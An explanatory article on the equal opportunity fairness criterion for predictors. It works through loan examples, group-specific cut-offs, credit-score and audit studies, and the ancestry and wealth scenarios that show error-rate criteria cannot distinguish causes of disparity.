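# Equal opportunity as a fairness criterion for predictors, and the historical and unobserved bias it cannot see

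## What equal opportunity requires of a predictor

Equal opportunity is a criterion for judging whether a predictor treats groups fairly. A predictor is a rule that uses facts already on file to guess something unknown about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion for decisions about loans, college places and promotions. For loans, it requires that, among people who would repay a loan, the share who get one be the same in every group.

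The proposal appeared in the same year as a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that many US states and localities use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. The news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. The score's maker answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. Both statements were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect predictor cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Like ProPublica's standard, equal opportunity compares the mistakes a predictor makes about each group.

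### Predictors, outcomes and error rates

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that builds predictors from past cases with known outcomes. A lender's file on a past borrower contains covariates, written X, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. It also contains the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The protected attribute, A, is membership in a group, such as a race or sex, on which the decision should not discriminate. With two groups, A is 0 or 1. A learning algorithm searches the files for a rule that uses X, and sometimes A as well, to produce a guess at Y, written Ŷ and read "Y-hat". Most such rules compute a score for how likely repayment is, then approve everyone whose score clears a cut-off.

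Deleting A from the data does not stop a predictor from using it. *Classification*, a chapter of the 2023 textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of Pinterest. A visit to the site is only weak evidence that the visitor is a woman, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together identify a person's sex quite accurately. If group membership helps to predict Y, a learning algorithm will in effect reconstruct it. Checking whether a predictor discriminates therefore requires examining its decisions as well as its inputs.

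Two rates describe those decisions. The true positive rate is the share the predictor accepts among people whose outcome is positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the predictor accepts. The vertical bar means "among those with". For a lender, the true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one. A repayer the lender turns down is a false negative.

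The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because they swap when the outcome coding is reversed. Analysts looking for risky people often code default or reoffending as the "positive" outcome. Under that coding, the defendants in ProPublica's analysis who had high-risk scores but did not reoffend were false positives. If not reoffending is coded as Y = 1, the same defendants are false negatives, the kind of error that equal opportunity concerns.

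### Demographic parity and the case against it

A common statistical test of fairness at the time was demographic parity. It requires the same acceptance rate in every group, whatever the outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt and colleagues made two objections to it, and credited both to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A small example brings them out. A lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. According to the records, 600 of those in group 0 repay and 400 of those in group 1 do. (Suppose for now that the lender has an outcome on record for everybody.)

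The lender satisfies demographic parity if it approves 500 people in each group, even if it chooses carefully in group 0, where all 500 repay, and at random in group 1, where about 200 repay and 300 default. A repayer's chance of a loan is then 83% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. *Classification* describes a similar case in hiring, where the carelessly chosen recruits do worse and their group acquires a bad track record because of the employer's carelessness. This can happen without malice, since an employer that has mostly hired from one group has more data on that group and predicts better there.

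The other objection is that even a lender that foresees every outcome and approves exactly the people who will repay can fail demographic parity. Its acceptance rates here are 60% and 40%, and to equalize them it would have to refuse people it knows will repay or lend to people it knows will default. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, argues that because heart failure is more common in men than in women, nobody should want a prediction of it that has no correlation with sex.

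The objection about careless selection is arithmetic, and it is hard to see how a defender of demographic parity could answer it. The objection about the perfect predictor assumes that the difference in Y between the groups does not result from injustice. That assumption seems safe when Y is heart failure, but not obviously so when Y is loan repayment. Someone who thinks past exclusion explains why 400 people repay in group 1 and 600 in group 0 may see nothing wrong with a criterion that a perfect predictor of Y would fail.

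### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

In words, the true positive rate is the same in every group, and so is the false positive rate. Acceptance rates may still differ between groups, but only because the outcomes do. Equal opportunity keeps the half of this that concerns people with the good outcome:

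P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity places no requirement on how the predictor treats people who will default. It is therefore weaker than equalized odds and usually leaves the lender more room for accuracy and profit. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria because, in each group, it accepts everyone who will repay and no one who will default.

Now let the lender be good at its job but not perfect.

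| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as repaying (Y = 1) | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, among those recorded as repaying | 480 | 320 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |

Equal opportunity holds because 480/600 and 320/400 are both 0.8. The criterion compares the share of repayers who get loans in each group, so it can hold even though 160 more repayers get loans in group 0 than in group 1.

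The table does not show how the lender treats defaulters, which determines which of the other criteria it meets. Suppose it also approves 40 of the 400 defaulters in group 0 and 60 of the 600 in group 1. Both false positive rates are 10%, so equalized odds holds too, with overall approval rates of 52% and 38%. This is a small example of the conflict in the COMPAS dispute. The error rates are equal, but 92% of approved applicants repay in group 0 and 84% in group 1, so an approval does not mean the same thing in both groups. If the lender instead approves 200 defaulters in group 1, its approval rate is 52% in each group, and it satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

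The lender could also keep choosing carefully in group 0 but approve 800 people in group 1 at random. About 320 repayers and 480 defaulters in group 1 would get loans, and the true positive rate would still be 80%. So equal opportunity does not fully meet the objection about careless selection, because it allows careless selection as long as enough repayers get loans. Equalized odds would rule it out. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equal opportunity can make loans easier to get for defaulters in a group the lender predicts badly. They reply that the lender bears the cost and can reduce it by predicting better. That is a fair point about incentives, but it leaves out the harm a default does to the borrower.

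Demographic parity and equal opportunity can conflict even when the groups repay equally often. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt) presents an interactive example with simulated "blue" and "orange" loan applicants who are equally likely to repay but whose credit scores have different distributions. When the bank gives loans to the same fraction of each group, a smaller share of blue repayers than of orange repayers get one. The bank can give repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan by setting a suitable cut-off for each group.

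### What the comparison holds fixed

Equal opportunity conditions on the recorded outcome Y, not on the covariates X. Two repayers with very different incomes and debts therefore count as alike, and the lender may approve one and refuse the other, provided that it approves repayers in each group at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Dwork and colleagues had wanted similar people to receive similar decisions, which requires a measure of similarity between people that is difficult to construct. Conditioning on Y avoids the need for that measure, but it treats Y as the standard for who deserves a loan.

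Y, however, is a recorded value, and it may differ from the true outcome it is supposed to measure, as an arrest differs from an offence. The wording of an explanation can obscure this difference. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains equal opportunity with a university that admits the same proportion of "truly qualified" men and women. To check this, a real university would have to use whatever measure of qualification is in its records. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measurement of Y may be unreliable or biased, and that meeting their criterion does not conclusively prove fairness.

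Some later authors use the same name for a different criterion. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) cites Hardt and colleagues for equal opportunity but defines it as the requirement that people with the same covariates get the same decision whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 1), for every x

In *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) call a causal version of this idea "equal opportunities" and state that it differs from equalized odds. "Covariate-based equal opportunity" is a less confusing name. A lender that uses only credit scores and applies the same cut-off to everyone satisfies the covariate-based criterion. But it violates equal opportunity in the original sense if a smaller share of repayers in one group score above the cut-off. Using a separate cut-off for each group to correct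 this violates the covariate-based criterion, because two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions.

The confusion also affects criticism of equal opportunity. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* says the criterion may fail to account for historical or unobserved bias because it conditions only on observed covariates. That reason applies to the covariate-based criterion but does not automatically apply to the original, which does not condition on covariates. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* does use the original definition, and objects that it "disregards the mechanism by which group differences arise". This criticism is valid, because nothing in the formula depends on how anyone came to have Y = 1 or Y = 0.

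### Four ways bias can lie behind equal rates

Researchers often describe such mechanisms with a causal diagram, a drawing of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In A → X → Y, group membership A affects a covariate X, such as income, which in turn affects repayment Y. Because no arrow runs directly from A to Y, the diagram also assumes that group membership affects repayment only through income. In X ← U → Y, a common cause U, perhaps family wealth, affects both income and repayment, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The arrows are assumptions, and researchers can seldom determine their direction from the data alone.

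*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Matt Kusner and colleagues, lists equality of opportunity among the existing definitions and raises the question of how any of them could deal with historical bias. For the lender with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, bias could remain in any of these places:

- Labels may be wrong. If a debt collector is quicker to record a default against people in group 1, some of them repaid and count as defaulters, and the 80% leaves them out. In the diagram, an arrow runs from A to the recorded outcome without passing through the true one.
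- People may be missing. A lender learns whether somebody repays only after lending to them, so applicants whom an earlier loan officer turned away have no Y and enter neither rate.
- The records may be accurate and the disadvantage inherited. Past exclusion from jobs or housing can lower incomes in group 1, and lower incomes can cause real defaults, along the path A → X → Y.
- A cause that nobody measured may affect several of the recorded variables at once, like U when family wealth is not on file. The lender may then misjudge how much of the gap between 600 and 400 repayers comes from group membership, and through which covariates.

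## How a predictor is adjusted to satisfy equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues showed that a lender can make a predictor satisfy equal opportunity without retraining it, by changing only the rule that turns scores into decisions. They call the result a derived predictor. It makes decisions from the score R and the group A, with no further use of the covariates X. To choose the rule, the lender needs to know how many repayers and defaulters in each group have each score. These counts are enough, so whoever makes the adjustment does not need to see individual files or know how the score works.

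### One cut-off per group

The method starts from a graph called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For one group, the lender calculates the false positive rate and the true positive rate at every possible cut-off, then plots the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that nobody gets a loan, to the top right, where it is so low that everybody does. If the score predicts well, the curve climbs steeply at first, because lowering the cut-off lets in many repayers before it lets in many defaulters. Each group gets its own curve because a score can predict better in one group than in another.

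Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height on each group's curve. The lender picks a rate, draws a horizontal line at that height, and finds each group's cut-off where the line meets its curve. It then adds up the profit or loss, repeats this for other rates, and keeps the cut-offs with the best result.

The lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 600 repay in group 0 and 400 in group 1. Suppose it earns one unit on each repayer and loses four on each defaulter, and its score predicts repayment less well in group 1.

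| Common true positive rate | Group 0 cut-off | Repayers and defaulters approved | Group 1 cut-off | Repayers and defaulters approved | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 | 300 and 10 | 650 | 200 and 36 | 316 |
| 70% | 650 | 420 and 20 | 600 | 280 and 60 | 380 |
| 80% | 600 | 480 and 40 | 550 | 320 and 120 | 160 |
| 90% | 550 | 540 and 70 | 500 | 360 and 240 | −340 |

With no fairness constraint, the most profitable of these cut-offs is 650 in both groups. The profit is then 396 units, but only 50% of repayers in group 1 get a loan, compared with 70% in group 0. The best way to satisfy equal opportunity is to keep 650 for group 0 and lower the cut-off to 600 for group 1. This gives loans to 80 more repayers and 24 more defaulters in group 1, and profit falls by 16 units.

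A real score has hundreds of possible cut-offs, but the lender doesn't need to try them all. Hardt and colleagues show that plotting the loss against the common true positive rate gives a bowl-shaped curve with a single minimum. Ternary search finds this minimum quickly by comparing the losses one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discarding the outer third next to the point with the higher loss, and repeating the process on the remaining range.

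### Why equalized odds may need a coin toss

Each group's curve rises from 0% to 100%, so a horizontal line at any height meets all of them. That is why equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group. (The argument assumes that the curves have no gaps. If many applicants share a score, or the lender has only a yes-or-no prediction to start from, it may have to randomize here too.)

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must also have the same false positive rate, which puts them at the same point on the graph. Their curves may meet only at the corners, where everyone or no one gets a loan. In the example, a cut-off of 600 gives group 1 a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. No cut-off gives group 0 both rates, since its false positive rate is only 5% when its true positive rate is 70%.

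The lender can still satisfy equalized odds by making decisions about group 0 less accurate than the score allows. It approves everyone in group 0 above 700, refuses everyone below 550, and tosses a coin for those in between. On average it approves 420 of the group's 600 repayers (70%) and 40 of its 400 defaulters (10%). Profit falls to 300 units, the best available under equalized odds with these cut-offs. The coin toss helps nobody in group 1, and some repayers in group 0 lose a loan that a fixed cut-off of 650 would have given them.

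### How close the result is to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a finished score is no worse than building fairness into the training if the score is ideal. An ideal score gives each applicant's probability of repaying as accurately as X and A allow. No predictor that satisfies equal opportunity, however it uses X and A, has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from that score.

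They also bound how much the lender loses by starting from an imperfect score. The bound depends on the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of people above it under the actual score and the share under the ideal one, measured separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If no mistake loses the lender more than one unit, the derived predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable under the criterion by at most 2√2, or about 2.8, times that difference. For example, a difference of two percentage points adds at most about 0.06 units per applicant. The bound gives some reason to train for accuracy first and adjust afterwards. But a lender can't use it to check its own predictor, because nobody has the ideal score, and a derived predictor can be near the best possible and still be poor if X contains little information.

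In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, to test many researchers' assumption that such a simple method could be improved on. They took the most accurate model for each task, gave it group-specific cut-offs, and compared it with models whose training data or training procedure had been altered to make them fairer. At every level of departure from equalized odds, the cut-offs matched or beat the alternatives.

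Earlier comparisons had often held the cut-off method to exact equality while rival methods achieved it only approximately. They had also started from underlying models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt corrected the second problem by "unprocessing" each fairness-constrained model, which means choosing the cut-offs that make it most accurate, to see how good its underlying scores were. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had come from a fairness method, so those methods can help find better scores. The results are for tabular data with equalized odds as the criterion, and they could differ for images and text. Theorists have also constructed cases in which adjusting a model after training is not the best approach.

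### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had published in summary form. The scores run from 300 to 850. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

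Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates, and 82% of people at that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that makes money on people whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%. For this lender, approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing a non-defaulter. They computed the most profitable cut-offs under five rules.

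| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but under it Black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed that disparity and cost the lender 30% of its profit, while equal opportunity cost it 7%. Equalized odds was expensive for the same reason as in the coin toss example: the score was most accurate for white people, but the lender had to classify every group as badly as the one for which the score was least accurate. The lender also became more cautious, which made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

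The data are historical, so the percentages don't show what a lender would lose today. The percentages also depend on Hardt and colleagues' choice to count default on any account, which they made because a higher default rate makes the difference between the criteria clearer. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia later tried a version of the method on credit-bureau records from 2000 to 2021. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, grouped people by whether they lived in a lower-income neighbourhood, since the records do not include race. With one cut-off for everyone, 91% of creditworthy people in other neighbourhoods would get a loan, compared with 85% in lower-income ones. Meursault and colleagues left the first group's cut-off where it was and lowered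 the second group's until the rates matched, so that nobody's chances fell. With the better of their two models this cost about 0.6% of simulated profit. Adopting that model in place of a simpler one had gained about 1%, so a lender making both changes together would probably come out slightly ahead. (Whether US lending law permits separate cut-offs is unclear.)

The two studies compared different groups, and the neighbourhood study had a gap of only six percentage points to close, which helps explain the difference between 0.6% and 7%. The loss from imposing equal opportunity evidently depends on how unequally the score predicts for different groups to begin with.

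### Who pays for poor prediction

That dependence gives a lender an incentive to predict better, because doing so cuts the cost of satisfying equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues pointed to this incentive in defending the criterion. Suppose a lender predicts repayment badly in a small group. If it simply maximizes profit, it will refuse most of the group, including many people who would repay, and learning to identify those people may never be worth the expense. They are denied loans because of the lender's ignorance and can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender instead loses money on the extra defaulters it approves. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker.

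In the worked example, the adjustment raises the number of defaulters the lender approves in group 1 from 36 to 60. The lender saves four units for each defaulter it learns to recognize, so the adjustment increases what it can save by researching group 1.

Under equal opportunity, the lender's loss grows with the size of the badly predicted group, so a very small group gives the lender little reason to invest in better predictions. Equalized odds creates a much stronger incentive, because one badly predicted group, however small, limits how accurately the lender may treat everybody. The low cost of equal opportunity also somewhat weakens the incentive to improve predictions. If satisfying it costs 0.6% of profit, few lenders will object, but few will spend much on research to get the 0.6% back.

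*Classification* discusses an objection to equalizing error rates. When groups have different rates of positive outcomes, the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates, and equalizing them makes decisions in some group worse than they could be. The chapter responds that unequal error rates raise the question of who is harmed by mistakes, particularly when those people are already disadvantaged. It adds that if nobody can find a way to predict better for such a group, that is a reason to question using machine learning for the decision at all.

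### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the positive outcome in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that the conflict in the COMPAS dispute comes from requiring a calibrated score to have the same average in every group, both among people with the positive outcome and among people with the negative one. Equal opportunity concerns only people with the positive outcome, so their proof does not rule out combining it with calibration. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score can satisfy one of these two constraints, but that meeting calibration and that constraint together is no better than randomizing a percentage of the predictions. Group-specific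 cut-offs avoid this because they change only the decisions and leave the score calibrated.

### What it costs to check

This adjustment treats the true positive rates as known. Hardt and colleagues ignore sampling error because, with two groups and two outcomes, there are only eight numbers to estimate, and a large, balanced sample gives them accurately. Auditors often don't have such a sample.

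The relevant sample contains only people with the positive outcome, and every group must have enough of them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), which is about companies that might falsify their answers to an auditor, shows that changing the decision for one such person changes their group's true positive rate by one divided by the number of people in that group with the positive outcome.

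The lender from the earlier example approves 80% of repayers in both groups. With 600 repayers in one group and 400 in the other, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in these approval rates runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 3,100 repayers in each group. Since only 40% of group 1 repays, the lender would need about 7,700 applicants from that group with recorded outcomes.

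The numbers can be much smaller in real data, even when the whole dataset is large. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited models that predict which hospital patients will be readmitted within 30 days. They had 19,938 test records, but the true positive rates for the two smallest racial groups were calculated from only 43 and 31 readmitted patients. In the group with 31, changing one decision moves the rate by more than three percentage points.

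Zhang and Chu studied whether a fixed model passes or fails depending on the hardware, software and numerical precision used to run it. In one audit by sex, a language model that classified people as employed or not had an equalized-odds gap of 5.15 points at full precision and 3.94 points in a lower-precision configuration. The limit was 5 points, so the model failed in the first case and passed in the second. At the cut-offs set in advance, every verdict that changed had a confidence interval that already included the limit, so it was too uncertain to rely on even before the configuration changed.

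Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries it takes to audit a model for fairness. Their simulated auditor submits one case at a time to a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, and stops when there is enough evidence that the gap between men and women is above or below 5 points. On Adult, a standard census dataset, the auditor reached the right verdict on demographic parity in every run for two models, after about 200 queries on average. For equal opportunity, it could use only the 3,362 people with high recorded incomes, and it ended without a verdict in 80% of runs for one model and 70% for the other.

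Sample size is only part of the explanation. The demographic parity gaps were about 17 points, far above the limit, while the equal opportunity gaps were about 8 points, and under any criterion it is hard to tell whether a gap near the limit exceeds it. On a newer census dataset, Pitsiorlas and colleagues found smaller differences in the number of queries needed, and for one model the equal opportunity audit needed about half as many as the demographic parity audit. Their experiment does establish that an auditor can run out of positive cases before reaching an answer.

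The problem grows when auditors look at groups defined by several attributes, such as older Hispanic women. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that such groups can be so small that the confidence intervals allow no meaningful conclusion, and proposes separate statistical tests for large and small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses this approach to calculate the smallest disparity an audit can detect in a group of a given size. An equal opportunity audit would have to count only the group's positive cases, which makes the smallest detectable disparity larger.

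Finally, an auditor has to wait to check equal opportunity, whereas anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can check demographic parity on the day the lender decides. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, points out that equal opportunity is extremely hard, and often impossible, to estimate at that stage because the outcomes do not exist yet. In the 2003 credit data, outcomes took up to two years to arrive.

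## Why the criterion cannot tell the causes of a disparity apart

To check equal opportunity, an auditor needs each applicant's group, recorded outcome and decision from the lender. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of these three facts, meaning the share of applicants with each combination. If the lender produces a score, the score takes the place of the decision. Two lenders with the same joint distribution either both pass or both fail an oblivious criterion, even if one judged applicants by their incomes and the other by their surnames. Equalized odds and demographic parity are also oblivious, as is the standard that the maker of COMPAS defended, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in every group.

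One reason for choosing an oblivious criterion was that the formulas behind many scores are trade secrets, so outsiders can only compare the scores with outcomes and group membership. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) gives COMPAS as an example. ProPublica had the scores of 11,575 defendants, along with their race, their criminal histories and whether they reoffended, so it could calculate error rates without knowing the formula or its exact covariates.

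The other reason for using an oblivious test was caution. Hardt and colleagues argued that an auditor who goes beyond such a test has to interpret particular covariates or make causal assumptions about them, and they wanted to avoid both. They then worked out the limits of oblivious tests.

### The ancestry scenario and the wealth scenario

They did so with two imaginary scenarios, which are easiest to follow for loans.

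In the ancestry scenario, one group repays more often than the other, and the lender has two covariates. X₁ is a stand-in for group membership, such as the profession of an applicant's great-great-grandfather, and is connected with repayment only through that membership. X₂ is a record of financial activity that is related to group membership only through repayment, so repayers have similar records in both groups, and so do defaulters. The most accurate score combines X₁ and X₂, which lowers people's scores for belonging to the group that repays less often. Hardt and colleagues say this resembles profiling. A score based on X₂ alone seems fair, and it satisfies equalized odds.

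In the wealth scenario, the lender's only covariate is wealth, X₃. One group is richer than the other, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth itself, without group membership. This score violates equalized odds and equal opportunity because repayers in the richer group are richer on average than those in the poorer group, and a larger share of them clear any given cut-off. To satisfy either criterion, the lender has to adjust for group membership, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination".

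So the most accurate score treats people differently by group in the ancestry scenario, while the corrected score does so in the wealth scenario. Proposition 6.1 of the paper proves that the two scenarios can still have the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes.

### Why the joint distributions are identical

The proof uses an example. To keep the formulas short, Hardt and colleagues code both A and Y as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Half the applicants belong to group +1 and half to group −1, and Y = +1 means repayment.

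In the ancestry scenario, the chance of repaying depends on the group:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

This comes to 88% in group +1 and 12% in group −1. The stand-in X₁ equals A. The financial record X₂ equals Y plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is R = X₁ + X₂, and the corrected score is C = X₂, which equals R − A.

In the wealth scenario, wealth in each group follows a mixture of two bell curves, again with standard deviation 1. In group +1, 88% of people come from a curve centred on 2 and 12% from one centred on 0. In group −1, 12% come from a curve centred on 0 and 88% from one centred on −2. A person with wealth x repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), whatever their group. The best score is R = X₃, and the corrected score is C = X₃ − A.

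Three things determine the joint distribution of A, R and Y, and they match:

- **Group sizes.** Each group has half the applicants in both scenarios.
- **Scores within each group.** In the ancestry scenario, R is A plus Y plus noise. The 88% of group +1 who repay have scores centred on 2, and the 12% who default have scores centred on 0. In group −1 the centres are 0 for repayers and −2 for defaulters. These are the mixtures that wealth follows in the wealth scenario.
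- **The chance of repayment at each score.** In the ancestry scenario, the odds of repayment in group a (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting) are e^(2a). A financial record of x is e^(2x) times as likely for a repayer as for a defaulter, so it raises the odds to e^(2(a + x)). Since a + x is the score r, the chance of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)) in both groups. The wealth scenario has the same formula by design.

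The corrected score changes nothing, because in both scenarios it is R − A.

Now suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above zero. At a best score of zero an applicant is equally likely to repay or default, so this cut-off suits a lender for whom both kinds of mistake are equally costly. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are the same in both scenarios:

| | Best score | Corrected score |
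|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, group +1 | 861 of 881 (97.7%) | 741 of 881 (84.1%) |
| Repayers approved, group −1 | 60 of 119 (50%) | 100 of 119 (84.1%) |
| Defaulters approved, group +1 | 60 of 119 (50%) | 19 of 119 (15.9%) |
| Defaulters approved, group −1 | 20 of 881 (2.3%) | 140 of 881 (15.9%) |

The best score fails equal opportunity badly, and the corrected score passes. Using a cut-off of zero on the corrected score is the same as using cut-offs on the best score of 1 in group +1 and −1 in group −1. These cut-offs also equalize the false positive rates, so here the lender satisfies equalized odds without randomizing any decisions. However, the share of applicants the lender misjudges doubles from 8% to 16%.

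### What the correction does to two applicants

In the ancestry scenario, suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a financial record of 0.5. The best score is 1.5 for the applicant from group +1 and −0.5 for the one from group −1, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second, although they differ only in ancestry. The corrected score removes this penalty for belonging to group −1. It is 0.5 for both applicants, and both get a loan.

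Suppose two applicants in the wealth scenario, one from each group, both have wealth of 0.5. Each has a 73% chance of repaying. The best score doesn't adjust for group membership, so the lender approves both. The correction adds such an adjustment, which makes the score −0.5 for the applicant from group +1 and 1.5 for the one from group −1, so the lender now refuses the first.

One reason to welcome that adjustment might be that past exclusion made group −1 poorer, but the error rates contain no information about how the wealth gap arose. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) presents the problem as a dilemma. Anyone who calls the best score fair because of its statistics must accept direct use of group membership in one scenario, while anyone who calls the corrected score fair must accept a group adjustment in the other. This is especially awkward where the law forbids using the protected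 attribute, because no one can tell from the statistics whether the lender used it.

Choosing a different oblivious criterion doesn't help. When the best score is 0.5, the chance of repayment is 73% in both groups, so the best score meets the standard that the maker of COMPAS defended. The corrected score doesn't meet it, because when that score is 0.5, the chance is 95% in group +1 and 27% in group −1. An auditor using this standard will therefore prefer the best score in both scenarios, just as an auditor using equalized odds will prefer the corrected score in both.

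### Why more covariates do not settle the question

Even with X₁, X₂ and X₃ for every applicant, an auditor could still be unable to tell the two scenarios apart. Hardt and colleagues point out that the three columns can be identical in both, with X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂. In the ancestry scenario, X₃ is calculated by adding the other two columns, whereas in the wealth scenario it is a measurement, and X₂ is calculated by subtracting A from it. If wealth causes repayment, giving applicants money will make them more likely to repay, but if X₃ is only a sum, changing it will not affect anyone's behaviour.

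A year later, Hardt and five other researchers turned this into a general theorem in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017). They call a criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the score, the group, the outcome and the covariates. This is broader than an oblivious criterion, which leaves out the covariates. They ask whether group membership affects a score by a route that people have not agreed to accept. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as a legitimate reason for the difference will look only for effects of sex that bypass it. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can, in general, determine whether the best score or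 the best equalized-odds score is free of unaccepted effects of group membership. The proof uses the ancestry and wealth scenarios. If wealth is an acceptable reason for a difference in scores, the best score is free of unaccepted effects in the wealth scenario but not in the ancestry scenario.

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge a possible weakness in the theorem. The two causal diagrams normally imply different patterns of correlation, and the distributions match only because some effects cancel exactly. In the wealth scenario, group membership affects the corrected score both through wealth and through the subtraction of A, and these effects cancel among people with the same outcome. Researchers often assume that exact cancellations don't occur. This assumption, called faithfulness, lets them use correlations to rule out many diagrams. Baer and colleagues agree that such cancellations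 are unusual unless someone has constructed the variables to produce them.

However, a lender constructs a variable in this way when it corrects a score, because it chooses the adjustment so that the effects of group membership cancel among people with the same outcome. That is why Kilbertus and colleagues say that violations of faithfulness arise naturally in the design of predictors. An auditor with the original measurements is in a better position, but has to know that they are original and assume that nothing else cancels. Even then, several diagrams with arrows in different directions may fit the same correlations. The theorem therefore shows that data are not enough to find the causes of a disparity without assumptions about how the data arose.

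### The warnings that came with the criterion

Hardt and colleagues warned that meeting their criterion does not prove a predictor is fair, and that violating it does not prove the predictor is unfair, as the wealth scenario illustrates. They recommended using the criterion to discover and measure possible concerns, which people who know the field must then investigate. When he announced the work, Hardt called it "by no means the final word".

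"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tells users to choose a reliable target but gives no test for one. It advises them instead to examine how people define and collect the outcome in each field. It also advises a lender to use separate cut-offs for different groups only when it can no longer improve its predictions by collecting better covariates and more data.

In the wealth scenario, they accepted that the correction amounts to a kind of affirmative action and defended it. They argued that because the score is uncertain, it is more strongly related to group membership than repayment is. This holds in the example, where repayment rates in the two groups are 88% and 12%, a gap of 76 percentage points, while the best score approves 92% and 8%, a gap of 84 points. The corrected score approves 76% and 24%, a gap of only 52 points, so the correction does much more than remove the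 extra 8 points. The defence therefore has to rest mainly on their other argument, that the lender should bear the cost of its own uncertainty.

In the shorter version in the conference proceedings, Hardt and colleagues kept the definition of obliviousness and the advice about reliable targets but left out the two scenarios, the proposition and the warning about proof of fairness. They strongly encouraged readers to consult the full paper.

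### Which criticisms the authors foresaw

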